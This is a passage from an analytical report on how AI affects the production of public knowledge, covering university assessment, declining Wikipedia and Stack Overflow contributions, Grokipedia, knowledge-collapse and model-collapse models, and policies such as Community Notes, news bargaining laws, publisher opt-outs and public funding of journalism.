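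Replacing essays with oral exams in eight courses a year would cost about $53 more per student, which is small compared with most American tuition. Finding enough examiners is harder, since the oral exam for this one course would take a single examiner 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. MIT's committee recommends oral exams and semester portfolios, and accepts that they may require more teaching assistants or smaller classes.

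A supervised exam is the easiest way to establish who did the work. The committee objects that a few hours leave little time for careful thought. If exams count for nearly everything, students also have less reason to put effort into long projects, and an employer who wants someone to run a six-month project learns little from a two-hour test.

In an oral exam, the examiner can ask why a student chose one method over another, so it is hard for the student to pass with work she doesn't understand. STOC's video requirement has the same purpose, but an examiner can also interrupt. The drawbacks are that oral exams can't be anonymous, examiners may differ in strictness, and confident speakers have an advantage. A university could check for these problems by having two examiners grade the same recordings independently, though this would take more staff time.

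Regular conversation may also teach better than written homework. *What's Old Is New* (2026) reports that small-group tutorials improved learning in a ten-week probability course. The comparison group submitted graded homework, which staff advised them to do without AI. Both groups took the same in-class exams. But nobody enforced attendance at the comparison group's weekly classes, so the tutorial students may have spent more time on the subject.

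To grade the process, instructors have to collect evidence while students are working. Higher Ed Dive reports that MIT's committee wants students to write by hand in class early in a project, then meet regular deadlines and receive feedback at each stage. The early handwritten work matters because AI can produce convincing rough drafts as easily as a finished essay.

Allowing AI makes sense where graduates will use it at work. MIT's committee says students in its main software engineering class can now build nearly professional programs in one term, which leaves more time to compare designs. The mark then measures what a student can do with AI, which employers need to know. At UMass Amherst, economists let one section of 29 students use AI, with guidance and disclosure, and banned it in another section of 28. Exam scores did not differ measurably, though the AI section was more satisfied.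 With groups this small, the margin of error is about 0.5 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed effects as large as those in Sierra Leone.

Harvard will limit the number of A grades for undergraduates from autumn 2027, mainly because of grade inflation. Employers learn nothing from an A that everyone receives, so making As scarcer should help. But a cap does not make an A harder to get for a student whose AI writes the essay. MIT's committee argues against caps because students competing for fewer top marks would be more tempted to use AI this way.

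### Who decides what counts as knowledge?

In *The Transformation of Epistemic Agency and Governance in Higher Education*, Lindebaum, Nolan and colleagues (2026) argue that universities risk losing more than reliable marks, because they are giving technology firms power over what counts as knowledge. The paper starts from the ideal of the nineteenth-century scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt, in which professors and students produce knowledge together and learn to reason in public. It argues that language models make ideas more alike and, because they work with what people have written down, leave out tacit knowledge, such as a nurse's sense that a patient is getting worse.

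As universities adopt AI systems for reading, writing and tutoring, research and teaching adapt to what the systems handle well. Academics and students who used to create knowledge become "epistemic consumers", who check or pass on what a company's product supplies. Lindebaum and colleagues call the result "organized immaturity", in which people lose some of their capacity to reason for themselves in public. They think this loss would weaken democracy and would be hard to reverse because recovery requires the lost abilities.

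This is a theoretical argument, and its account of what AI can do is too narrow. A system that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis did more than rearrange what people had already written. The argument's claim about power is better supported. *AI threatens universities' ability to bolster democracy* (Lindebaum and Islam, 2025) reports that the University of Oxford has given all staff and students ChatGPT and that Syracuse University has signed up to Anthropic's Claude. Google supplies schools with Gemini and also produced some of the best evidence that Gemini teaches well. Even in the 19-university trial, where instructors designed the tools, the researchers built one of the platforms with Google.

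There is also a strong case for wide access. If a university buys no licence, students with money will pay for the best models and the rest will use free ones. In the 19-university trial, 84% of the instructors who used AI valued the help it gave students on demand, including on evenings and weekends when no teaching assistant was available. The Turkish pupils learned less when they used an ordinary chatbot in an obvious way, so it is too simple to argue, as a reader who replied to Lindebaum and Islam's article did, that AI is a threat only when staff and students refuse to learn to use it well. But an unenforceable ban on AI in coursework would leave students to find their own way of using it.

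A supplier gains more power over a university partly when the university can't easily leave. A university that keeps its own teaching materials and can run them on a competitor's model is in a better position than one whose courses work only on one company's platform. Lindebaum and Islam also want independent research centres to test companies' claims. For teaching, they suggest that students first write from their own reading and then criticise an AI's attempt at a similar task. But students can use AI to write both parts unless they do the first in a supervised room.

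## Who will keep producing the knowledge that AI systems draw on?

When a chatbot answers a question about a council contract or a software bug, it usually relies on something a person found out and wrote down. If people read the chatbot's answer instead of the original, the newspaper loses income and the volunteer who wrote the explanation loses readers. AI systems could then reduce the supply of new material they depend on. The best evidence on whether this is happening comes from Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, where volunteers write the material and the records are public.

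### Wikipedia's readers and editors

In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, reported that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% from the same months of 2024, and blamed AI search and social platforms. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* explains that the Foundation had first revised its count, because bots built to avoid detection had caused a surge of apparently human visits around May. If similar bots had inflated the 2024 figures undetected, the real fall was smaller. According to Pew Research Center, bots and other automated visitors produced more than 88 billion views in 2025.

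Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, isolated the effect of Google's AI Overviews on search traffic. Google gave these summaries to all American users in May 2024 but did not begin rolling them out in the European Union until 2025. They therefore compared search visits to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the same articles in German and, separately, in French. From May to December 2024, English visits fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, or about 100 million visits a month.

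Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole loss, their search visits fell by 12–14%, close to the 16% that Agarwal and Sen's experiment implies for websites in general. The 12–14% figure is an upper estimate because Google extended the summaries to other countries during 2024. The comparison also assumes that English and German traffic would otherwise have moved together. They had diverged slightly before May, and a later divergence about half as large as the biggest earlier one could explain the result.

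Wikipedia sells no advertising, so a lost visit means a lost chance to recruit a volunteer or a donor. The Wikimedia Foundation warned that "fewer volunteers may grow and enrich the content", as quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. So far, the evidence that losing readers reduces editing is thin. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe a study by Lyu and colleagues, which found that recent, popular articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost more readers than other articles after ChatGPT's launch. The evidence that people edited them less was weaker.

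### The questions programmers stopped asking

Contributions to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask and answer questions in public, have nearly stopped. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where early ChatGPT was little help. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to the other sites. Weekly posts had already declined from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, but they then dropped to 40,000 in half a year.

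Stack Overflow received 1,442 questions in July 2026, down from 207,204 in its busiest month, March 2014, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). Nobody has established how much of the later fall AI caused. Techzine reports that many users also blame hostile moderators.

Easy questions declined fastest. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used a language model to sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Subjects that people had already asked about many times also lost share to rarer ones. Both changes would be expected if programmers take a question to AI when its training data contain many similar ones.

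Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists, but the number of advanced questions can fall even as their share rises if the total shrinks enough. In *Stack Overflow logged 1,442 questions in July 2026*, Fernandez (2026) reports 1,336,266 questions in 2022 and 108,981 in 2025. If the Python shares held for the whole site, advanced questions fell from about 200,000 to under 60,000. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues likewise found that experts cut their posting about as much as beginners did, though another study, summarised in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), found that mainly newer users left.

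Kallel and El Louadi point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) that programmers may be solving as many problems as ever, but in private chats and company wikis. If so, less knowledge has been lost than the counts suggest. But the next programmer with the same bug cannot find a solution in someone else's chat. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add that the AI company owns the record of that chat and can learn from it, while its competitors cannot. The site's owners need not suffer financially either. According to Techzine, they reported growing revenue, and they also sell a version of the site to businesses.

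### An encyclopedia written by AI

In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, which Musk presented as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he called politically biased. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias on 1,000 subjects chosen from Wikipedia's most-revised articles.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Volunteers, helped by bots with routine tasks | xAI's model Grok |
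| How a reader challenges an error | Edits the article; a public history records each change | Suggests a correction for review |
| Citations to news reports | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Citations to academic work | About 27% | About 10% |
| Citations per 1,000 words | 34.0 | 21.8 |

The share of Grokipedia's citations that went to user-generated material, such as posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times Wikipedia's. These categories describe a source's type rather than its quality, and a government statistic can be better evidence than a newspaper article. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025), an earlier audit that addressed quality more directly, found that the first version of Grokipedia cited more questionable sources than Wikipedia. It also found that some citations were to conversations with the Grok chatbot, which means that AI answers were used to support other AI answers.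 Neither audit measured how many of the articles' claims were true.

Grokipedia also draws a good deal on the work of the Wikipedia volunteers it was meant to replace. Mehdizadeh and colleagues cite a comparison by Mohammadi and Yasseri in which about a third of its entries closely resembled Wikipedia's. They also describe a study by Leung and Strumpf of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies. After Grokipedia launched, the biographies with a Grokipedia counterpart gained readers and human edits, so the AI competitor seems to have increased the work done by Wikipedia's editors.

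### When cheap answers pull people towards the middle

Two formal models describe how AI could reduce what a society knows even if its answers are accurate. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, represents the full range of knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. The simulation then runs in rounds:

- Each of 25 people chooses whether to learn in the traditional way, to learn from a cheaper AI system, or to learn nothing.
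- Traditional learning can turn up an idea from anywhere on the curve, but the AI system supplies ideas only from the middle.
- The 100 most recent things that people learned make up public knowledge. People earn more if their contribution brings it closer to the true curve, and they use past rewards to judge which method is worth the cost.
- Every ten rounds a new generation arrives, which takes existing public knowledge to be the full range of what there is to know.

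Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 when the AI system cost as much as traditional learning. It was 0.22 when AI was 20% cheaper, which Peterson reports as 2.3 times further from the truth, and 0.40 when AI was half the price. Each person chose what looked like the better bargain, but the combined effect of their choices was that public knowledge lost the tails of the distribution.

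The narrowing can correct itself, because rare ideas become more valuable as they become scarcer. If people notice this quickly, they return to the traditional method and much of the narrowing disappears. Without generational turnover, public knowledge loses its rare ideas but does not keep narrowing.

The result also depends on how narrow the AI system is. Peterson's default system never supplies anything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which excludes over two-fifths of the curve. With a limit of two standard deviations, the effect is minimal. To illustrate narrowness in real systems, Peterson asked two small language models to list twenty languages, 100 times each. They mentioned Italian 508 times and a sign language once, although slightly more people use sign languages than speak Italian. Those models are now old, and a user could have asked for sign languages. Kusumegi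 and colleagues found that people read more widely after Bing added a chatbot, which also suggests that Peterson's default limit is too pessimistic for people who use AI to explore.

### When good advice weakens shared effort

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes general knowledge, such as which sleeping pills make older people fall, from knowledge of a particular case, such as what else one patient takes. Its model assumes that knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge, and that people who work hard to solve their own problems also produce a little general knowledge, without being rewarded for it. A doctor who works out why her patient fell learns something that would help other doctors, but her reward comes from helping the patient. In the basic model, AI gives advice only about the particular case.

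Let *X* be the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely people know the facts they share. In simplified notation, it changes from one period to the next as follows:

1/*X*(next) = 1/(*X* + *A*) + *d*

Here *A* is what everyone's effort adds, and *d* is how much existing knowledge goes out of date as the world changes. Suppose that *X* is 10, *A* is 2 and *d* is 1/60. Then 1/12 + 1/60 = 1/10, so the stock stays at 10. If good AI advice leads people to halve their effort, *A* falls to 1 and the stock drops to about 9.3 in the next period. The stock would eventually settle at about 7.3 if effort stayed at that level, but people with less general knowledge also gain less from studying their own case, so they cut their effort again.

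Whether this decline stops depends on how strongly people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. The critical value of this elasticity is 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward reduces effort by about a third. Below 4, better AI advice lowers the stock of knowledge, but the stock settles above zero. Above 4, a stock that starts too low shrinks to zero, and once AI advice is accurate enough, any stock does. Welfare therefore rises at first as AI becomes more accurate, then falls.

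Pooling knowledge works in the opposite direction. If more people share what they learn, the same effort adds more to the stock, and AI advice can become more accurate before it causes knowledge to collapse. But a single global AI system may be a poor way to pool knowledge. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues use a companion model to show that specialised systems trained on local or topic-specific data improve learning, while replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing.

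The model shows only that a collapse is possible. Kallel and El Louadi point out that it does not estimate the elasticity on which the result depends. The elasticity is probably low for doctors, who must complete years of training whatever AI can do, and higher for forum volunteers, who can leave at any time. Kallel and El Louadi also note that people may spend the effort they save on harder problems and share what they learn. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations never overlap and that everyone in it has the same preferences. It therefore leaves out older people who pass on what they know and people who enjoy finding things out.

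### When AI learns from AI

Language models can lose knowledge too, if developers train them on text that earlier models wrote. Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse in a 2024 *Nature* paper. In one example that Peterson reproduces, they gave a small model a passage about medieval church towers to continue. After nine generations of models, each trained on the output of the one before, the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

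When models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare facts are lost first. Suppose that one document in 1,000 mentions a certain side effect of the sleeping pill, and that a model reproduces this frequency perfectly. If it generates 1,000 documents to train its successor, the chance that none of them mentions the side effect is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, a successor trained only on those documents cannot recover the fact, and each new generation may lose more. *ForTIFAI* (2025) gives a simpler demonstration, in which a program repeatedly fits a bell curve to data drawn from its previous curve. Within 1,000 generations, the curve's spread shrank almost to zero.

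Developers can avoid most of this by keeping the real data in the training set. If every generation also trains on the original 1,000 documents, each one can learn about the side effect. Peterson cites work showing that adding real data can preserve the original range under some conditions, although in another study even small amounts of AI-generated data did lasting damage to an image model. Shumailov and colleagues' result is therefore a reason to train AI models carefully, but it doesn't show that they will get worse.

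Old data does not cover recent events, however, so AI systems also search the web, where they can find their own earlier answers. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates this and also describes a version that AI-text detectors would miss. For example, a writer asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time, then writes an article about them in her own words. The next chatbot that finds the article may treat ChatGPT's list as independent evidence. The paper acknowledges that writers who all relied on Google's top results had a similar effect, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

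### Can AI find things out for itself?

AI systems have produced machine-checked proofs of new mathematical results, so they no longer depend entirely on what people have already discovered. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can produce real novelty where a system can test its own output, as in games, the search for faster algorithms and formal proofs. In an extension of their model, they add this contribution to the stock. In the example above, an AI system that added 1 each period would exactly replace the effort people had withdrawn, and one that added 2 would keep the stock at 10 without any human effort. If AI adds anything at all, the model no longer has its worst outcome, a stock of zero.

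This reply is strong for subjects where a test can show whether an answer is right. That includes much of programming, where an AI system can run code to check that it works, so it may no longer need the Stack Overflow answer a volunteer would have written. But unless someone publishes the solution, other people's AI systems have to work it out again. People also still ask one another about tools that are too new for anyone to have written much about them. Han and colleagues found that the share of questions about OpenAI's programming interface rose almost nineteenfold after ChatGPT's release.

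The reply is weaker for an encyclopedia. Wikipedia forbids its editors to publish original research, so they summarise what others have found, and an AI system may learn to do that equally well. But it would still need others to do the research and reporting. For example, almost a third of the citations in Grokipedia, which the AI system Grok writes, are to news reports.

AI could do only part of the work of reporting on a town council. If the council streams its meetings, AI could cheaply transcribe all of them and compare ten years of contracts, which no reporter has time to do. This could restore some of the scrutiny that towns lost when their newspapers closed. But a transcript contains only what people said in public. To learn why the same contractor keeps winning, a reporter may have to persuade a nervous clerk to talk, find a second source and take responsibility if the story is wrong,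 and someone has to pay for that work. No program can check the clerk's account the way the software Lean checks a mathematical proof.

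## Which policy remedies have been tried, and do they work?

Some governments now make technology companies or taxpayers help pay for reporting. Other remedies include corrections to false posts, researcher access to platforms' records, alternative feed rankings, AI labels and changes to peer review. Each remedy can be judged by which of the four jobs it supports, how good the evidence is, and what it could damage.

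### Correction by the crowd

Community Notes, which X rolled out in October 2022, is a form of certification. Contributors propose short notes on posts they think are misleading, and other contributors rate the notes. Readers see a note only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Contributors tend to rate their political opponents' notes as unhelpful, according to research cited in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), so the larger side would win a simple majority vote.

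X's software infers who usually disagrees from past ratings, without asking anyone's party. In simplified form, it models each rating as

rating = *μ* + *i* + (*r* × *n*)

Here *μ* is the average rating across all notes, *r* is the rater's position on a scale of viewpoints, and *n* is how strongly the note appeals to one end of that scale. The remaining term, *i*, is the note's helpfulness after the software has allowed for viewpoint. A note needs an *i* of about 0.40 to appear.

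Suppose two notes respond to the post accusing doctors of hiding the danger of a sleeping pill. Ninety raters are in a group at −1 on the scale, ten are in a group at +1, and *μ* is 0.2. The first note mocks the author, and 90% of the large group but only 10% of the small one call it helpful. The second links to the drug regulator's warning, and 70% of each group call it helpful. In total, 82 raters call the first note helpful and 70 the second. But *i* is the average of the two groups' rates minus *μ*, which gives 0.30 for the first note and 0.50 for the second, so only the second appears.

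Once a Community Note appears on an X post, reposts fall by nearly 50%, and replies and quotes by over 30%, according to research reviewed in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). But most notes never appear. On 91% of posts where someone proposed a note, no note was ever rated helpful. Notes are also slow. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health posts and found that a median of 10.4 hours passed before someone wrote the first note, and another 7.2 before it got a verdict.

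Together these limits shrink the effect a great deal. If 80% of a post's reposts come before its note appears (an invented figure), halving the rest prevents 10% of the total. If only 9% of posts with a proposed note ever show one, then the reduction across all such posts is

0.09 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.009

or about 1%, assuming the posts are equally popular.

A correction might also make users more careful about what they post, but the evidence conflicts. The review describes studies in which people whose posts received notes later posted less often. But *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared 29,049 misleading posts that got a visible note with 28,886 similar posts whose notes stayed hidden, and found no detectable drop in the corrected users' later misleading posts. This is the more convincing evidence on whether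 public correction changes what people post, because it compares visible notes with hidden ones.

X began letting AI systems propose notes in 2025, with people still doing the rating. AI could cut most of the 10.4-hour delay. It would help less with rating, where 87.9% of the health notes never got enough votes for a verdict, and a large number of machine-written proposals could leave fewer raters for each note. Replies may help find the posts that need attention. In *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025), over 99% of posts that later showed a note had drawn a fact-checking reply before anyone wrote the first note. Many ordinary posts had also drawn such replies, so their number is a better signal than their presence. By the time a first note typically arrived, posts that later showed a note had an average of 70 fact-checking replies, compared with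 about 9 for ordinary posts.

The main danger is that platforms treat crowd-written notes as a substitute for professional fact-checking. In 2025, Meta replaced its fact-checking programme in the United States with a similar crowd system. Volunteers can link to a regulator's warning or a newspaper's investigation, but they seldom have time to do that kind of work themselves.

### Making platforms pay for news

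News bargaining laws help fund journalism. Australia's 2021 code allowed the government to force a platform into arbitration with publishers over payment. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week. The government then softened the law, and both Facebook and Google signed private deals with publishers. The government never used its power against either company. The code succeeded in getting money to publishers, but it depended on the platforms wanting to carry news, and in 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, said it would not renew its deals.

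Canada passed a similar law in June 2023, and Meta responded by removing news from Facebook and Instagram there. Outlets did not make up the lost engagement elsewhere, and their total engagement across five platforms fell by 43%, according to the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality* (2024). About 30% of the local outlets that had been active on social media stopped posting on it. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) reports that engagement on Facebook fell by about 64% for national outlets and 85% for local ones.

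A year later, only 22% of Canadians knew about the block, and the Observatory found no sign that people had gone looking for news on other platforms. Some news still reached users because people in political groups posted screenshots of articles, which drew about as much engagement as links had before the block.

But lost engagement is a poor measure of lost readers. Pixel Envy's *Meta Restricted News in Canada One Year Ago* (2024) quotes outside estimates that, between June 2023 and June 2024, visits to news sites fell by 28% at the Toronto Star and 7% at the CBC but rose by 12% at City News. These are rough figures for large outlets, and small papers that relied on Facebook probably did worse.

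Google stayed and agreed to pay Canadian publishers C$100 million a year until 2029. *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* (Geist, 2026), a law professor's critical account, reports that C$60 million of this was paid out before anyone had verified the claims. Some recipients told the auditor they had made more money before news disappeared from social media.

Meta may yet carry news in Canada again without paying for it. In November 2026 its Canadian policy director said the matter would "very likely" be settled in trade talks with the United States (Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*). Under the rumoured terms, Meta would get an exemption and carry news again, then negotiate AI licences with publishers of its choice (MediaPolicy.ca (2026), in *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*). The story relies on one anonymous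 official, and the head of the publishers' association doubts it. Unifor, a large Canadian union, nonetheless took the reports seriously enough to protest in a letter on 2 December (*Standing up for the Online News Act*, 2026).

In August 2026, Australia passed a law that prevents companies from avoiding payment by dropping news, as Meta had done. A large search or social media company with more than A$250 million in local advertising revenue now owes 2.5% of that revenue whether or not it carries news. It can reduce or eliminate this levy by making deals with at least eight news businesses (Stan, 2026, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*). Each dollar paid to a large publisher reduces the levy by $1.50, and each dollar paid to a smaller one reduces it by $2, but no single deal can offset more than a quarter of the levy.

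A platform with A$1 billion in local advertising revenue would therefore owe A$25 million. It could clear that debt with about A$16.7 million in deals if all its partners were large, or A$12.5 million if all were small. The law is designed to make deals cheaper than the levy. It also makes deals with small papers the cheapest option, which gives platforms a reason to sign them that the 2021 code did not.

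This design is better than Canada's, but it is too new for anyone to know how it will affect reporting. Large publishers have already influenced it. According to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026), the government lowered the limit from a quarter to 17%, then restored it after Nine and News Corp complained. The same article notes that the law does not cover AI platforms, which now answer readers' questions.

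### Letting publishers opt out of AI summaries

Britain has approached AI summaries through competition law. Google handles more than 90% of British searches, and publishers that wanted to stay in its results had little choice but to let it use their content in AI summaries too. The Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA) *Publisher Conduct Requirement*, imposed in June 2026, obliges Google to let publishers withhold their content from AI Overviews, AI Mode and its other generative AI, including from training. Google must also credit sources clearly and give publishers figures on how users engage with their content in AI search features. The CMA's *Publisher CR Notice* bars Google from punishing publishers that opt out, "for example by downranking their Search Content".

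Most of these duties were due to take effect in early December 2026, and controls for individual pages were due by March 2027. Google has built a control, has begun testing it with some British site owners, and says it will extend it worldwide (Mediaweek's *UK publishers win Google AI search opt-out*). Many British publishers have already used it (MediaCat's *Study*).

Several publishers asked the CMA to go further and make Google run separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could see and block each one themselves. The CMA judged that controls inside Google would work about as well at lower cost, because under either system someone would have to check how Google used the pages it collected. Publishers therefore have to rely more than they would like on Google's compliance reports and the CMA's reading of them.

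Opting out does not get publishers paid. Suppose ten newspapers report the regulator's warning about the sleeping pill. If nine opt out, Google can write its summary from the tenth, and the nine lose the few clicks that links in the summary would have brought. They would gain only if all ten opted out, and each has a reason not to. The competition lawyer Tim Cowen, who campaigns for publishers, points out that the rule has no mechanism for payment and that publishers struggle to establish what their content is worth to an AI company.

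The CMA hopes that the right to refuse will strengthen publishers in negotiations, and it will count the deals that follow. If none do, it says it may bring in "further measures to ensure a fair exchange of value" (CMA). In the meantime, opt-outs could damage the distribution of public knowledge. If the most careful publishers opt out and careless ones don't, AI answers will draw on worse sources.

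### What the courts have decided

American publishers have mostly failed to win the same protection through antitrust suits. Abu-Fadel reports that Judge Amit Mehta dismissed claims against Google by the education company Chegg and the publisher Penske Media, and rejected a proposed class action by Arkansas newspapers. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google's use of online content for AI breaks competition law.

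Copyright cases have produced more money but no settled rule. American law permits some copying as "fair use", depending partly on whether the copy harms the market for the original. In June 2025 a federal judge found that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book. Also in June, another judge ruled for Meta, largely because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of lost sales. He suggested that plaintiffs with better evidence might win. The New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft concerns journalism directly, and in April 2025 a judge allowed its main copyright claims to proceed.

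Even a clear victory for publishers in these cases might do little for the town paper, because copyright protects an article's words but not its facts. If a chatbot states in different words which contractor won the council's contract, the company that runs it may owe the paper nothing, even though that fact was the most expensive part of the story to produce.

### Opening the platforms' records

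The European Union's Digital Services Act supports the production of knowledge about platforms, though it does not fund or correct anything directly. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year whether their design creates serious risks, for example to elections or public debate. They must then reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit and publish the results. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

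Companies that assess their own risks have a reason to understate them, so the law's rules on access for researchers may be more valuable than its rules on self-assessment. Platforms must let qualified researchers study public posts. Since October 2025, researchers can also request internal data, such as records of what a ranking system showed to whom. They apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent and can keep the data secure, then sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes if the request would expose trade secrets or create a security risk.

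Researchers have so far obtained published risk reports, a large public database of moderation decisions, and patchy access to public posts. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. The best experiments on feeds still relied on browser extensions or Meta's cooperation. Companies can also withdraw access they offer voluntarily. The Canadian Observatory measured the effects of the news block with CrowdTangle, a tool that Meta shut down in August 2024.

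If researchers do get the internal data, they could learn what happened when a platform changed its ranking for a whole country, which experiments on individual users cannot show. Sharing the data poses some risk to users' privacy, which the vetting is meant to limit.

### Public and charitable money

Governments can also fund news directly. The eighteen-country survey by Van Aelst and colleagues linked public broadcasting to greater political knowledge, though it could not show which came first. Local reporting is also well suited to public funding because it benefits even people who never read it.

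In the United States, by contrast, Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion in July 2025 that it had already approved for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, or roughly $1.60 per American per year over two years. The corporation, which is now closing, passed federal money to local radio and television stations. President Trump had accused the national networks, NPR and PBS, of political bias. But NPR got only about 1% of its budget directly from the government, while some small rural stations relied on federal grants for much of theirs. A cut aimed at national journalists therefore fell hardest on places with the fewest other sources of news.

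The episode shows how a government can exert political control by cutting funding to journalists it dislikes. A government can also keep funding an outlet but choose its editors, as ruling parties did with public broadcasters in Hungary and Poland. Long funding periods and boards whose terms outlast a government make both harder, but a determined majority in the legislature can repeal these protections.

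Tax credits leave less to a politician's discretion, because any outlet that meets the definition receives them. Since 2023, Canada's credit has repaid outlets 35% of the first C$85,000 of each newsroom employee's salary, or at most C$29,750 per employee. This helps a paper that can nearly afford its reporter, but not a town whose paper has already closed. Outlets also receive the credit regardless of what their journalists cover. Canada's 2026 budget extends it to large broadcasters such as Bell and Rogers. Geist argues that taxpayers, instead of the web giants that were meant to pay, are now subsidising media giants.

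Charitable foundations can move faster than governments and take more risks. In 2023, Press Forward, a group of American foundations, promised more than $500 million over five years. If spent entirely on reporters at $80,000 each, $100 million a year would employ 1,250, fewer than one for every four remaining newspapers. Donors also choose the places and subjects they like, and can lose interest.

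### The free-speech objection

Critics of many of these laws argue that the state should not police information. Officials who can fine a company for creating "risks to public debate" can pressure it to remove lawful opinions. The company loses little by deleting one user's post, so it will tend to delete too much. Officials can also be wrong, and those who decide what counts as misinformation during an epidemic may later have to change their minds.

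The objection is strongest against rules that require a regulator to judge the harm speech does, and the European risk assessments come close to that. It is much weaker against rules that apply regardless of what anyone said. Researchers have the same right to see ranking data whether the posts are true or false. The Australian levy depends on advertising revenue, and the British opt-out depends on the publisher's choice. Community Notes involves no government and leaves the post up.

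Payment rules require someone to judge which outlets count as news, and a government could write the definition to favour friendly outlets. But a published definition applies to everyone and a court can review it, whereas under the deal rumoured in Canada, Meta would choose which outlets to pay and would not have to explain its choices.
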